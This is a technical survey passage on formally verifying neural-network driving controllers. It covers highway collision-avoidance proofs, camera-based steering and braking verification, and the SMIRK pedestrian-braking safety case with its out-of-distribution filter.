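Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials from random starting states that satisfied the invariant, so that a safe response always existed. The lead car made an emergency stop, and the following car had only its minimum guaranteed braking. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the trials. With the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward, the score used in training, rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The monitored car never idled, while the shielded car idled in 6.3% of time steps.

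The proof alone did not guarantee that the trials would be crash-free. The monitor was written in Python and did not use the verified translation into machine code that exists for this method. A shield of this kind normally checks the network's actions only while the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. The simulator departed from those assumptions so often that the shield would have been switched off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the test of those assumptions to check only the invariant, then had to loosen its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The changes were sensible, but in states that violate the proof's original assumptions, the evidence for the car's safety comes from the experiment.

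### A smaller network with better training

Prebet and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the training conditions. The simulator moves other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study traffic congestion, and these cars seldom brake hard. The network also trained with full braking power, although the specification guarantees less, and probably started from too narrow a range of positions. These conditions did little to teach it to keep its distance.

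For a second network, they made 80% of the starting states satisfy the invariant and gave each car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control round. They set both the guaranteed and the maximum braking to 5 m/s². They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with network size.

The new network had no crashes in 1,000 trials with a braking lead car. By the reasoning used earlier for test drives, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states drawn the same way. NCubeV then found 11,059 counterexample regions in the same network.

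| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate in 1,000 trials with a braking lead car | 99.6% | 0% |
| Cars in the verified situations | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking lead car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The table shows how much 1,000 random trials can miss. It doesn't show that the second network was worse, because the two checks covered different situations. The number of regions also depends on how the network divides up its inputs, so it doesn't measure how often a driver would meet them.

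The experiment cannot show whether the smaller size contributed, because the size, the training and the braking assumption all changed at once. But low capacity alone does not make a network unsafe. Braking is always allowed from any state that satisfies the invariant, so a network with no hidden neurons that always braked would pass verification, though it would be useless. Capacity affects how closely a network can follow the curved boundary between safe and unsafe accelerations, and therefore how much progress it can make without crossing that boundary. The 2025 results do not establish whether 32 neurons are enough to follow the boundary closely.

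### Crashes made by the simulator

Prebet and colleagues replaced the second network's action with an emergency stop, but the following car still crashed in 181 simulations of ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking lead car. The proof rules out such crashes. They happened because the simulator used Euler's method, which moves each car in short steps as if its speed were constant during each step.

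At ten steps per second, the simulation overestimates braking distance because each step uses the car's speed at the start of that step. A car braking at 5 m/s² takes 41 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m, and 91.5 m from 30 m/s instead of 90 m. Suppose the faster car's position is 55.3 m behind the slower one's when both start braking. By exact calculation, their positions end up 5.3 m apart, leaving 30 cm between the bumpers. In the simulation they end up 4.8 m apart, which counts as a crash. At 100 steps per second, they end up 5.25 m apart and do not crash.

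Prebet and colleagues found the same pattern when they refined the time step. The false crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes the network had caused remained. Time-step errors therefore explain few of the network's crashes, but they matter when testing a controller close to the limit of a proved rule, where a difference of half a metre changes the result.

Prebet and colleagues call the wider problem the model-to-simulation gap. Their model and simulator differed in what "brake" does, how hard the car can brake, how other cars behave and how motion works between time steps. Because of such differences, a network can learn exactly what the simulator rewards and still break a rule proved for the model. The researchers generally treated the model as correct because it matched the written specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model could be at fault. Both only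 approximate real driving, so a developer has to compare them with measurements from real cars.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers one lane, so it does not apply when another car cuts in. It also assumes exact positions and speeds. In the 20 m/s example, if the following car is really doing 21 m/s and the lead car 19 m/s, idling requires 34 m instead of 25 m. An error of 1 m/s in each speed is therefore enough for an unsafe action to pass the rule. Engineers could allow for known measurement errors by using the worst values within their bounds, but the following car would then have to keep a longer distance.

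Bounded braking is just as important. If the lead car hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once, the following car at 20 m/s needs 45 m to stop, but the rule lets it idle at 30 m. The following car must also achieve its guaranteed braking, which depends on tyres and road grip. In the table of distances, lowering that guarantee from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s² doubles the distance for idling. A developer could set the guarantee low enough for wet roads, which would make the car cautious on dry ones, or adjust it using a grip estimate, which would need its own safety evidence.

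The model contains only one other car. When Prebet and colleagues verified the second network with up to five cars, they assumed that each car further ahead was faster than the one behind it. The two separate proofs also do not resolve what a car should do with traffic both ahead and behind, because the fallback is to brake for a car ahead and to accelerate for a car behind.

The proof shows that no collisions occur if these assumptions hold, but the assumptions still need testing. An assessor can ask for evidence for each one and write it into the safety case.

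### How large a network can be

NCubeV works on networks of rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ patterns, so the second highway network, with 32 units, has up to 4.3 billion.

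Most patterns never occur, so run times are far shorter than this worst case. For a simpler cruise-control problem, with a lead car at constant speed, Teuber and colleagues took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples. The largest networks they verified had 270 units and produced collision-avoidance advice for aircraft pilots. The steering network that Costa Vianna and colleagues trained by trial and error had 700 units.

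Newer methods are faster but have restrictions. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) certified a standard cruise-control benchmark in half a second, while the competing tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. Their check covers 50 time steps and approximates the cars' motion with Euler's method, so it gives no guarantee for longer trips or for the exact motion between steps. They still consider scalability the central obstacle.

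Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) went further in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* by repairing controllers that fail verification. They used controllers made of small lookup tables, which divide the possible inputs into cells and give one action for each. Their method traces a possible collision back to the earlier decision that made it unavoidable, then changes the action only in the responsible cells. It repaired all five of their cruise-control controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time.

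When the boundary of the safe states was known in advance, repair and verification together took about 2 seconds, compared with an average of about 1,760 seconds to retrain an ordinary network until NCubeV could certify it. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of controller differ. As before, the lead car drove at constant speed. When Kresse and colleagues retrained ordinary networks with a method that used no verifier, none became free of collisions, even in simulation. Similarly, better training improved the second highway network but did not make it safe.

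Verifiers can also be too cautious. In another task, Kresse and colleagues could not at first certify a controller that behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs. They could not tell whether the verifier had found a rare danger or overestimated where the car could go. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough to certify the controller, so the answer no longer mattered in that case. The highway counterexamples are stronger evidence of real danger, because thousands of them led to crashes in simulation.

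### Computing a safe set instead of deriving it

The highway rule relies on a formula for stopping distance. When the motion doesn't yield such a formula, a computer can search for a control invariant set, which *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) defines as a set of states, each with at least one permitted control input that keeps the system in the set.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) computed such sets for lane keeping in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*. Their network, with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, predicts where the car will be a tenth of a second later for a given steering angle, and a separate controller uses the prediction to steer. The simulated car was 5 m long and 2 m wide and drove at 6 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide.

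The state consists of two numbers, the sideways positions of the car's rear and front. Li and colleagues divided the safe range into 32 × 32 = 1,024 boxes. They then removed every box from which they could not find a steering angle that would bring the car back into the remaining boxes, and repeated this until nothing changed. With steering limited to 5 degrees, this took 27 rounds. With a limit of 20 degrees, they removed no boxes, because the car could always turn back in time.

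The result guarantees that the predicted car can stay in its lane forever. The prediction network approximates a simple formula for a car's motion, and the guarantee does not account for the network's small errors. Li and colleagues leave that mismatch for later work, so their proof, like the one in the highway study, covers a model rather than the system it represents.

The method also has a different size limit. The work for each box grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the same resolution, four variables would need about a million boxes and six about a billion. Dividing up the inputs this way is infeasible for a network that steers from camera images, where every pixel is a variable.

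## Camera-based steering and braking networks under formal verification

The highway controller received positions and speeds, so engineers could write its safety rule as a formula. A network that steers or brakes from camera images instead receives thousands of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that describes which combinations a real road can produce. Researchers have still proved properties of such networks by replacing the set of all possible images with a smaller set that a verifier can handle. The value of each proof depends largely on how well that smaller set represents what a camera would capture on a real road.

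### Why images make proof harder

The first obstacle is the number of inputs. Even a tiny greyscale image of 80 × 64 pixels gives the network 5,120, far too many to divide the input space into boxes as in the lane-keeping study.

It is also hard to state what the proof should cover. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that must respond correctly to every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Those images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Nobody can define "a wet road at dusk" in terms of pixels either, although any driver understands the phrase.

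The usual robustness condition starts from one image and lets each pixel change by up to a fixed amount. These changes don't resemble real changes in a scene. Suppose the road surface has a brightness of 0.4 and the lane marking 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, the set includes an image where both have a brightness of 0.55. The marking has vanished, and no network could steer by that image. A cloud that darkens the whole scene by 0.2 leaves the marking easy to see, but the darkened image is outside the set. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) object to these sets for the same reason, because a set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form.

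### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound by hand

Whatever the set of inputs, the verifier has to find the largest and smallest outputs the network can produce on it. An invented network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output y is a steering angle in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 2.1 degrees.

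1. **Try plain intervals.** The sum 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The angle is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3 degrees. This bound is too loose, because h₁ reaches 3 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 1 and not 0.
2. **Replace the intervals with straight lines.** If a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). It is also at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. Here h₁ is at most 1.5x + 1.5, and h₂ is at least α(2x − 1). With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and y is at most 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 degrees. That is closer, but still above 2.1.
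3. **Split a neuron.** The second neuron is off when x is below 0.5 and on when x is above it. The verifier treats these as separate problems.
4. **Bound the "off" branch.** Now h₂ = 0, and 2x + 1 is at most 2, so y is at most 2.
5. **Bound the "on" branch.** Both neurons are on, so y = (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) = 2 exactly.

The angle never exceeds 2 degrees, which proves the requirement. Setting α to 0 or 1 would have given a bound of 3 degrees, no better than plain intervals. Steps 1 and 2 are bound propagation, and the repeated cycle of splitting and bounding is branch-and-bound. If a branch still fails, the verifier splits it again or searches it for a counterexample.

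A verifier has to split only the neurons that could be either on or off, so a large network with few such neurons can be easier to verify than a small one with many.

### What alpha-beta-CROWN can do

Alpha-beta-CROWN is a widely used tool for this work. It optimises the slopes, α, and uses a second set of variables, β, to account for each split in the bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe its current abilities in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It accepts any function built from a list of supported operations, including convolutions, trigonometric functions and the softmax function found in transformers. An engineer can therefore join a controller to the equations for the car's motion and bound the two together. The tool can work on tens of thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

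The tool typically starts by searching for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds without splitting, and starts branch-and-bound only if those bounds are too loose. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" usually means the tool ran out of time. The tool can also return a guaranteed range for the output, or search for the control action that minimizes a given objective.

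Developers can also use the bounds during training, because the bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights to guide training. Li and colleagues report that, in one drone task, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

The tool works only on boxes, where each input has its own lower and upper limit. For states such as speed and distance, engineers can work around this by proving that every point in the box either lies outside the region of interest or satisfies the requirement. For images, a box of pixel values again includes images in which the lane marking has vanished. Researchers who verify camera-based networks therefore look for a few numbers to replace the pixels.

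### Eight numbers in place of 5,120 pixels

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, obtained such numbers from a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on 80 × 64 greyscale images from a simulated drive, with eight latent variables. Their method, SEVIN, then works as follows:

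1. It labels each compressed image with a steering value, so that a region of the eight-dimensional space corresponds to, say, right turns. This labelling is what they mean by "interpretable".
2. It encloses the points for each range of steering in a shape with flat sides.
3. It connects the decoder to the steering network, making one network that turns eight numbers into an image and the image into a steering value.
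4. It asks alpha-beta-CROWN whether every point in the shape produces steering in the right range.

Two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the 18-layer ResNet18, were checked against five requirements. Two requirements concerned only the steering direction, and three required the steering value to stay within a band. On clean images, the tool proved all ten network-requirement pairs in under a second each. With brightness changes or motion blur, it proved 45 of 50 cases, the slowest in 1.8 seconds. Proving the two direction requirements directly on pixels took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, roughly seven to eleven times as long.

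Four of the five failures involved the band for moderate right turns. In the fifth, which is more worrying, the tool could not prove that ResNet18 always steers right when it should at brightness levels between 50% and 150% of normal.

The proofs are fast partly because the requirements are weak. A network that turned the wheel only a hundredth of a degree to the right in a sharp right-hand bend would meet the direction requirement. The paper's formal definition also sorts the training images by the network's own output. If the definition is taken literally, an image of a left bend that the network mistakes for a right bend goes into the "right" region, where the wrong answer counts as correct. Sorting the images by the steering value that the simulator's autopilot recorded for each one would avoid this.

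SEVIN also covers one output at a time. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the car's motion, and therefore the closed loop, for later work.

### Steering between the test drives

Ghalan and colleagues wanted a bound on single images that would also predict whether the car stays in its lane. They rendered the same view twice in the CARLA driving simulator, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. A single number s, between 0 and 1, then blends the two:

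image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image).

The verifier has one unknown, s, instead of thousands. At each position along the road, it divides the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds how much the steering can differ from its value on the clear image.

A steering error matters mainly when it persists. If a car with wheelbase L drives at speed v and holds a steering error δ for T seconds, it moves sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L). At the test speed of 8.9 m/s (20 mph), an error of 0.84 degrees shifts the car by 8 millimetres in one control step of 0.2 seconds. Over 1.85 seconds it shifts the car by 67 centimetres, which is all the room it has in its lane. The researchers therefore average the steering error along the road and require the average to stay below 0.84 degrees, whatever the strength of the disturbance at each position.

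One network was trained on clear conditions and another on all four, on both a highway and an urban arterial road. The table gives each network's neuron count, whether the car stayed in its lane, and whether the bound met the limit.

| Network | Neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | Stayed, proved | Left, not proved | Left, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | Stayed, proved | Stayed, proved | Stayed, proved |
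| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | Left, not proved | Left, not proved | Left, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 101,888 | Stayed, not proved | Stayed, not proved | Stayed, proved |

The method proved 5 of these 12 cases, using a few minutes of GPU time for each, and never passed a network that left its lane. In the two cases where the network drove well but the method did not prove it, the verifier had found disturbances that vary from one position to the next and push the average error 18% and 21% over the limit. The network does produce those errors, so a more precise verifier could not have passed it. But the positions are about 14 metres apart, and lighting seldom changes between day and night over that distance.

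Ten of the twelve verdicts match the drives, but this overstates the support for the method. The researchers chose the figure of 1.85 seconds using the highway drives, so only the arterial road is an independent test. There, the network trained on clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Yet at the full strength used in those drives, its average steering error was only 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The method rejected the network because of weaker blends, where the error reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to these blends, but the car never encountered them. Errors to the left and right may instead have cancelled in the average, or the car may have drifted to positions where nobody had captured an image. The researchers plan to run drives at the intermediate strengths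 in later work, which would test their explanation directly.

The arterial case that passed in low sun is also concerning because the car drifted by 67 centimetres, its entire allowance. The method compares the extra error caused by the disturbance with the whole allowance, although this network had already drifted by 40 centimetres in clear conditions. The steering-angle limit also shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 60 mph it would be about 0.09 degrees if the 1.85 seconds still applied.

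A blend of a clear image and a bad-weather image differs from an image of milder weather. If fog lets through half the light from a lane marking 20 metres away, it lets through only an eighth from 60 metres, because the loss compounds with distance. An equal blend with the clear image gives the marking at 20 metres 75% of its clear-weather contrast and the one at 60 metres 56%. Real fog thin enough to leave 75% at 20 metres would leave only 42% at 60 metres. The blend therefore makes distant markings, which a car needs before a bend, too easy to detect.

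The study shows a trade-off between a network's capacity and how easily it can be verified. The car could not drive the arterial road at all without a larger network. Deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons, so the researchers recommend using wider layers instead of more layers.

### Emergency braking in the closed loop

A closed-loop proof starts from a set of states, computes every state the car could reach after each control step, and checks that none is a crash. For a camera-based network, the verifier also needs the images the camera could capture in each state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz, Corso and colleagues, introduced a way to generate these images for a taxiing aircraft. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce a camera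 image from the aircraft's position and a few latent variables, which represent everything else in the scene. With this generator in place of the camera, the closed loop contains only functions that a verifier can process.

Cai and colleagues applied the idea to a car approaching a stopped obstacle. The car's state is its distance from the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. They divided these states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each to find crashes. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe.

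The older method rounded the set of reachable states up to whole cells after every step, and the rounding errors accumulated until it could prove nothing. Cai and colleagues joined several control steps into one large network so that rounding happened less often. They proved 384 cells safe by joining two steps and 2,669 by joining three. They could not join more than three because each step adds another copy of the generator and the controller to the network.

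Akinwande and colleagues addressed the remaining cells with CLIPPER, the verifier that certified the cruise-control benchmark in half a second. It represents the controller and the car's motion over all time steps as one function. It can split on the car's state at any step as well as on neurons, for example by treating speeds above and below 10 m/s at step 15 separately. On a standard set of 12 problems with small controllers and no cameras, it solved 10, taking from 0.1 seconds to 14 minutes each, while the next-best tool solved eight. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed the reachable states for the four problems whose requirements fail.

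For the braking test, the generator and controller formed one convolutional network that ran 20 times a second. The car had to stop before reaching the obstacle. Once the car has stopped, it stays safe, so a proof over a limited time is enough, unlike in cruise control.

| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| Simulation found a crash | 3,463 |
| Cai and colleagues proved safe | 2,669 |
| CLIPPER proved safe | 1,116 |
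| Still undecided | 2,752 |

Together the two methods proved 38% of the cells safe. Many of the crashes are not evidence against the network, since no car can stop from 30 m/s in 5 metres. The earlier work took 374 GPU-hours and CLIPPER's experiments took another 120, while SEVIN's checks of a single output took seconds.

A simple calculation settles 1,105 of CLIPPER's 1,116 cells, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. Those cells are safe with any controller, so they provide no evidence about this one. Analysing the network settled only the other 11. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the undecided cells will require splitting neurons as well as states. CLIPPER can do this, but its rule for choosing splits never selected a neuron in their experiments. That was sensible on the benchmark problems, where most of the looseness came from the equations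 of motion. In one controller there, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either on or off.

### How much of the road the generator covers

All the braking proofs concern generated images. If the generator never produces a dirty lens or an obstacle painted the colour of the road, the proof does not cover them, however precise the verifier is. Cai and colleagues accept that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they argue that the approach goes beyond simulation and testing. This is fair, since the proof covers every combination of latent variables within its limits rather than one at a time, as a simulation does.

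In the braking test, four latent variables represent the weather, the light and the look of the obstacle, each limited to a narrow range between −0.01 and 0.01. The proof lets them change at every control step, 20 times a second, which is stricter than reality because an obstacle's colour doesn't change that fast. But it covers no appearance outside that range. Widening the range would cover more road conditions but loosen the bounds, so fewer cells would be proved. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the use of latent variables designed to make generated images diverse, when verification requires small sets of images tied to physical causes.

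Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees are limited by the range of images the generator can produce, and proposed measuring its recall, meaning how well it captures the space of plausible images. Measuring recall is much better than assuming it is high, but even a high score leaves many images uncovered. If a generator could reproduce 99% of the images from a real drive, a camera recording 20 images a second would still capture one outside the proof every five seconds on average. The missing images would probably come in runs, during unusual weather or roadworks, when a proof would be most useful. Recall can also be measured only against images already collected.

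Visual similarity also doesn't ensure that a controller will respond in the same way. Before settling on blended images, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog quite well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the image, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A generator's images could likewise score well on resemblance to real camera images and still cause the controller to respond differently.

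Parameshwaran and Wang come closer to the right measure by comparing steering outputs instead of the appearance of images. They assume that the controller's output on an image rebuilt by an autoencoder differs from its output on the original by no more than a small amount, and aim for about 1%. Engineers can measure this difference, but the limit holds only for the kinds of images they have measured. In the experiments, preprocessing removed almost everything except lane markings, so training did not require the autoencoder to reproduce objects such as fallen branches. Given an image of a branch on the road, it might rebuild an empty road. The proof would then cover the controller's output for an empty road, but not its response to the original image.

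Before relying on such a proof, a developer could test this by taking real images from roads and seasons left out of the training data, finding the closest image to each that the generator can produce within the proved limits, and comparing the controller's outputs on the two. The largest difference would have to fit inside the proof's safety margin. None of these studies ran that test on images from a real car, so their proofs hold for simulated or generated roads.

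## Pedestrian braking with a filter for unfamiliar images

A proof about a camera-based network covers only a stated set of images, and a car will eventually record one outside it. Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to check each image during the drive and discard the network's answer if the image is too unlike the training data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used this approach in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They released the code, the data and the safety case, which they believed was the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

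### From the SMILE projects to SMIRK

SMIRK came out of a series of Swedish research projects called SMILE. The report on the first project, *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), argued that engineers could not prevent every failure in advance because the networks are too complex and traffic is too unpredictable. It proposed a safety cage that would monitor the input to a perception network and trigger a safe action when the network became too uncertain. The 2018 literature review by Borg and colleagues also recommended safety cages, along with simulated tests of the whole system.

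The long-term aim was to split the system in the same way as the battery monitor, with a cage simple enough to check thoroughly or even prove correct. SMIRK, the result of the third project, departs from this plan because the main part of its cage is a second neural network, which needs its own safety evidence.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. The process continues if the time is under four seconds, which at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h means about 78 metres from a stationary object.
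2. An object detector called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
3. An autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
4. A few hand-written rules reject physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the result passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

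If a check fails, the car doesn't brake and the driver stays in control. The filter can therefore only cancel braking. It can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because the autoencoder then has no box to check.

The filter addresses ghost braking, the team's term for an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated this hazard as less severe than a missed pedestrian but much harder to control, since a driver can still brake for a pedestrian but cannot counteract a false stop. This reasoning works for driver assistance but not for a car with no driver. The reasoning is also a little odd for SMIRK, because a false stop is dangerous mainly when another car is following, and SMIRK's operational design domain excludes other traffic.

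### Reconstruction error and the threshold

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses its input by about 97% before rebuilding it, so it can rebuild accurately only the kinds of image it has practised on. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

error = (1/n) × Σ(x − x′)².

Two invented four-pixel images, with brightness from 0 to 1, show how the filter works. It reconstructs a pedestrian with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 as 0.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.45, with a mean squared error of 0.0019. It reconstructs a traffic cone with values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 as 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, with an error of 0.0075. SMIRK's threshold is 0.004, so the filter would accept the pedestrian and reject the cone.

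In practice, the errors overlap, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. Suppose the detector reports 200 pedestrians, of which 100 are people and 100 are other objects.

| Threshold | People the filter rejects | Other objects it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.004 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 15 | 1 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.004 to 0.002 prevents nine false stops and leaves twelve more people without emergency braking. If the detector mistook ten times as many objects for people, the same change would prevent 90 false stops and still leave twelve more people without emergency braking. The right threshold therefore depends on how common each situation is and how much harm each error does.

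The SMIRK team used a simpler rule and did not factor in harm. They set the threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of unfamiliar ones in their validation data. The data contained three pedestrian models and one unfamiliar shape, a cylinder.

They gave the autoencoder only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. With the whole image as input, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cylinder. The filter was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

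### AMLAS, stage by stage

The team built its safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, each ending in an argument, and prescribes 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. SMIRK's developers applied it as follows:

1. Scoping links the learned component to the hazards of the vehicle. A workshop identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and the team made pedestrian recognition responsible for both.
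2. The requirements stage sets measurable targets. The team adapted most of them from earlier work on pedestrian crossings, and reviewers from the partner organisations examined them in a formal inspection.
3. The data stage asks for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Scripts produced 616 simulated scenarios for each of eight pedestrian models, varying their speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios used basic shapes to stand for unfamiliar objects.
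4. In the learning stage, the team trained the detector from scratch. They chose its confidence threshold so that false detections stayed at 0.1% per image on validation data.
5. For verification, engineers who had not developed the network tested it on pedestrians and shapes it had never processed: a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid.
6. For deployment, the team put the component into the complete braking system and ran it in the simulator. They also kept a log of known errors, so that designers of other vehicle systems could allow for them.

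The operational design domain is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case for this domain is still dozens of pages long.

### What the verification found

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
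| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows give percentages of all images in the distance range. The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

The component failed the last requirement in the table as written in the specification, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement. The specification requires that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the limit in the test report is 3%. With the filter, 2.3% of sequences failed, so the component passed only under the test report's limit.

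The filter was necessary for the third requirement, and it rejected every cube and pyramid. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or about nine new misses for each false detection removed. That ratio reflects the dataset more than traffic, since about 96% of the images within 80 metres contained a pedestrian. The same imbalance makes the detector's false-detection rate look low. The rate before filtering would have been about 5% if calculated only over images without a pedestrian.

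The filter wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, of which 2,546 showed the road worker. With the filter on, the component missed him in 3.8% of his images, compared with 0.13% for the businesswoman, probably because his work clothes differed too much from what the three training pedestrians wore. Borg and colleagues discuss the lower accuracy for children but not this result, which is arguably the most important in the safety case. Road workers are among the people such a system most needs to protect, yet the component met its overall target for missed pedestrians despite these misses.

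All the wrong rejections happened within 50 metres. SMIRK's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" could make them worse, because an object that the filter rejects once stays rejected. If the closing speed is below 45 km/h, the four-second check begins inside 50 metres, and a wrong rejection of the first image would then stop the car from ever braking for that person.

The system tests did not show this happening. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a basic shape. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. They would have met after about a second, and full braking should normally slow a car much more in that time, so the result needed a better explanation.

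The 25 scenarios also cover less than the team says. They were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values, such as a child and a diagonal path, would occur at least once. Six pedestrian appearances and five walking angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them, so at least five pairs are missing.

### What the team conceded

Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They acknowledge that simulated data is weak, especially as a source of non-pedestrian examples. The simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the detector never encountered the bins, signposts and shadows of a real road. The radar model was also crude, with one signature for all people and another for all shapes.

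The team did not analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car, or to one in which several assistance systems work together. Because of liability concerns, industrial partners were so reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. This weakens the safety case, which relies on people being accountable for the evidence, and the team acknowledges it as a threat to validity.

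### Whether unfamiliar images predict failure

Such a filter is useful only if unfamiliar images are the ones the network gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviewed the methods and found reasons for caution. An unfamiliar input may be harmless. For instance, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that older methods for laser scanners flagged ordinary tree trunks in forests as unfamiliar objects. A filter can also miss an unfamiliar object that shares its texture or shape with a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction error, the measure SMIRK uses, is less accurate for data near the edge of the training distribution, and the road worker may well be such a case.

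They also object to treating a filter's accuracy as a measure of safety, because even a 1% failure rate can lead to serious hazards.

The opposite problem, a familiar image that the network misreads, may be more common. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether standard out-of-distribution methods could identify everyday photographs in which a detector had missed a person. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random image with a missed person as more suspicious than a random image without one, so guessing would score 50%. The three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, only slightly better than guessing. A person half hidden behind a car, for example, is hard to detect even though the scene is familiar.

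The paper's own monitor scored 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network. Unlike the standard methods, it had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the detector's failures. When the monitor screened out suspicious images at a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, up from 64.3%. In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. These were not driving images, and running a second large network takes time that an emergency braking system may not have.

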